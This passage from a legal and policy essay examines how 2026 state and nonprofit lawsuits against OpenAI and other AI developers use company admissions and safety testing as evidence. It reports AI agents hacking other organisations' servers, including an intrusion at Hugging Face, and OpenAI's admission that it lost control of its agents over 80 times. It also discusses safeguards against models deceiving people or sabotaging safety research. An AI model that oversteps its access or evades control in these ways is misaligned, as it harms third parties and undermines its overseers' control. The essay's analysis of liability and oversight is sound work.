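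Massachusetts had enough evidence to show that limiting outdoor tobacco advertising would help reduce underage use. The state still lost on that rule, because its ban within 1,000 feet of a school or playground would have covered about 90% of the area of its largest cities. Likewise, a state can prove a danger with a developer's own finding and still lose because its law is too broad.

In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), investors sued the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, for not disclosing reports that users had lost their sense of smell. They alleged that medical professionals had told the company about more than ten patients. Matrixx argued that so few reports were not material without statistical significance. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed because doctors and regulators also act on other kinds of evidence, including the timing of an injury and a plausible biological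 cause. But it also said that the existence of reports alone is not enough, and that their weight depends on their source, content and context.

A state could use that reasoning against a developer who dismisses a handful of break-ins by AI agents as anecdotes. But the court decided only that the investors could go ahead with their suit, and it considered what a reasonable investor would want to know, which is a much lower standard than proof of a risk of catastrophe.

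Internal research also featured in trials over social media. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found Meta liable for harm to young users after lawyers showed them the company's studies and staff messages. One internal survey of teenagers and their parents found that parental supervision had little connection with how well teenagers controlled their use. Meta said its opponents had picked documents selectively. Jurors gave no reasons, and New Mexico also presented evidence from undercover accounts posing as children, so it is unclear how much the research contributed. Like the tobacco papers, the research was most damaging where it contradicted what the company had told the public.

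### What the 2026 complaints quote

Florida sued first, on 1 June 2026, under its law on unfair and deceptive practices. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) names OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants. The state claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and alleges everything else "upon information and belief". Much of the quoted material is advertising, such as Altman's promise of a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", which the complaint contrasts with studies of chatbot errors and accounts of suicides and shootings. Many of those accounts come from news stories or other people's lawsuits, and the state would have to prove them separately.

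What Florida can use depends on who spoke and when. The state cites an analysis of one user's chat logs by Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI. Because he no longer works there, his analysis is not OpenAI's statement, though he could testify. The state also quotes something Dario Amodei wrote around 2019, when he worked at OpenAI. A court could treat that as OpenAI's statement if it concerned his job, but what Amodei says now, as Anthropic's chief executive, could not count against OpenAI.

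By September Florida had stronger evidence, and it asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Its attorney general argued that the company could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). The request reportedly cited incidents in which OpenAI's systems had hacked other organisations' servers, sometimes without the company's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). The state's focus had moved from consumer harms to loss of control within four months, largely because of what OpenAI and its victims disclosed during that time. The motion was still pending in mid-November.

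California sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of misleading and endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta brought the case under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times" during testing.

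The state could easily use that admission as evidence against OpenAI, unless the company made it in settlement talks, which the rules of evidence protect. Its weight depends on facts the state says it could not get. The 80 incidents could all be intrusions like the one at Hugging Face or brief lapses that harmed nobody, and nobody has published how many tests produced them. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

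Bonta also calls OpenAI's statements about the Hugging Face attack "self-serving" while relying on its admissions. This follows the logic of the evidence rules, which treat a company's statements as more reliable when they hurt the company. He tries to prove deceit by pointing to the gap between OpenAI's public assurances of strict control and the warnings its staff saw or missed, the kind of gap that decided *Philip Morris*.

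The complaint could weaken California's defense of SB 53 in court. Bonta describes the attack as "the predictable result of an internal culture at OpenAI". A company challenging the law would quote that as the state's own view that one careless firm was at fault, and would add that the state had found existing law sufficient to sue under. California could fairly reply that a lawsuit comes after the damage, and that its complaint also warns about AI development in general. Still, the state would be better off if the lawyers suing OpenAI and those defending SB 53 agreed on an explanation of the attack.

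Four nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business four days earlier. Nagle (2026), in *Just the Docs*, summarises the case as an attempt to freeze frontier development. The groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing systems more capable than the best they had on the day of filing, according to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices the groups call unlawful, which include deploying systems that hack other people's computers and letting AI improve itself.

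Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the companies' own warnings. It cites Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, and a Google DeepMind paper that describes harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". These passages contain forecasts and worries but no test results. The strongest is Anthropic's warning, in a document it filed on 10 November for its planned sale of shares, that a catastrophic AI incident might be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. This carries more weight than a casual remark because Anthropic faces legal liability if the document misleads investors. But companies also list every conceivable risk in such documents, since investors can sue over the ones they leave out.

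The table shows whose statement each quotation is likely to be.

| Statement in the complaints | Who made it, and when | Whose statement it is |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman machine intelligence might wipe out humanity | Altman, in a February 2015 blog post | Altman's, but not OpenAI's, which did not yet exist |
| OpenAI lost control of its agents over 80 times | OpenAI, to California's attorney general in 2026 | OpenAI's |
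| AI has a roughly 25% chance of going very badly | Amodei in 2025, as chief executive | Anthropic's |
| Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | Anthropic, in November 2026 | Anthropic's |
| Developing AI is like "summoning the demon" | Musk, in 2014 | Musk's, and doubtfully that of SpaceX, then a rocket company |
| Loss of control could be catastrophic and irreversible | Current and former OpenAI employees | Doubtful, unless OpenAI authorised them to speak |

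Florida can therefore use the 2015 post against Altman personally, while the nonprofits, who did not sue him, may struggle to use it against OpenAI. Each company's statements also count as admissions only against that company, so Amodei's 25% figure is not an admission by Meta, even though all five companies are defendants in the same case.

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex has not gone to court. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI released the model in February after rating it High for hacking. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards at that level against a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbids misleading statements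 about compliance.

OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for models with both hacking ability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It concluded from proxy tests and its experts' judgment that the model lacked that autonomy, but said it had no definitive way to measure it. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, and his office would not confirm or deny an investigation. A judge asked to impose a penalty would probably resolve real ambiguity in the company's favour, so the Midas Project has the harder legal argument even if its reading is more natural.

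### Whether lawsuits discourage testing

In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's own High rating exposed it to an accusation of breaking the law, though the company had given that rating only as a precaution. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the Midas Project would have had much less evidence. Recorded warnings create a similar risk. When Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, Attorney General James Uthmeier accused them of ignoring "internal and external safety warnings", according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to test less and write less down.

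Meta's history suggests that fear of litigation could stop a company's research. In 2020 its researchers began a study of people who stopped using Facebook for a week, and early results suggested that they felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. School districts suing Meta allege that the company buried the work, while Meta says it stopped the study because the method was flawed. In September 2025 former Meta researchers told a Senate hearing that company lawyers had interfered with research on children's use of virtual reality, which Meta denies. Neither dispute proves that fear of litigation was the cause, but both are consistent with it.

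The evidence is thinner for AI. OpenAI published a long and unflattering report in August, while 15 attorneys general were already pressing it, and it has continued to release detailed system cards. Its alleged reluctance to answer Bonta's subpoenas might reflect new caution or just ordinary defence tactics.

Companies also cannot protect themselves simply by not testing. American courts have long held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field, and in *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a federal appeals court held that this includes a duty to test. Once a lawsuit is likely, destroying records can also bring penalties. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) quotes the 15 states' demand that OpenAI keep everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion. Three weeks later, Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena for all potentially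 relevant documents. These pressures apply mostly after something has gone wrong, so they do less to protect routine tests that nobody is required to run.

One existing remedy is the rule on later safety measures. If a company makes its product safer after an accident, the other side generally cannot use the improvement to prove that the company was negligent before. OpenAI paused training its most capable models after Florida's September filing, according to a spokesperson whom Bot Mutiny quotes from Reuters. The rule would probably stop Florida from using that pause to prove negligence. But federal courts have generally not extended the rule to the investigation that follows an accident, so it would not cover OpenAI's August report. The rule is also irrelevant to a challenge to a law, where the state is not trying to prove negligence.

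A privilege for self-criticism would go further by letting a company withhold its candid internal reviews from opponents in court. A federal court recognised one for hospital staff meetings in 1970, but the idea has not spread far. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply it to a shipping company's routine safety reviews, finding that companies have enough incentive to conduct them anyway. California's courts cannot create privileges, so the Legislature would have to. A privilege could not cover a system card, which is already public, and a broad one would hide evidence that states need. A narrower version could follow the federal law on patient safety, which protects a hospital's analysis of its mistakes but not the underlying medical records.

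The more direct answer is to make testing mandatory, just as air-safety investigators examine a crash whether or not the airline wants them to. Developers could then no longer avoid damaging evidence by not testing, and their more careful rivals would no longer produce all of it. SB 53 already requires large developers to summarise their risk assessments, but it lets them choose the tests. If a law fixed the tests but let companies interpret the results, the argument would move to whether a model had crossed a risk threshold, as in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. An outside tester or a public agency could decide that instead, and its finding would have a better chance of being admissible against any company, including one that had published nothing. The state would still have to defend the testing requirement, but a rule about conduct should be easier to justify than one that compels companies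 to make forecasts.
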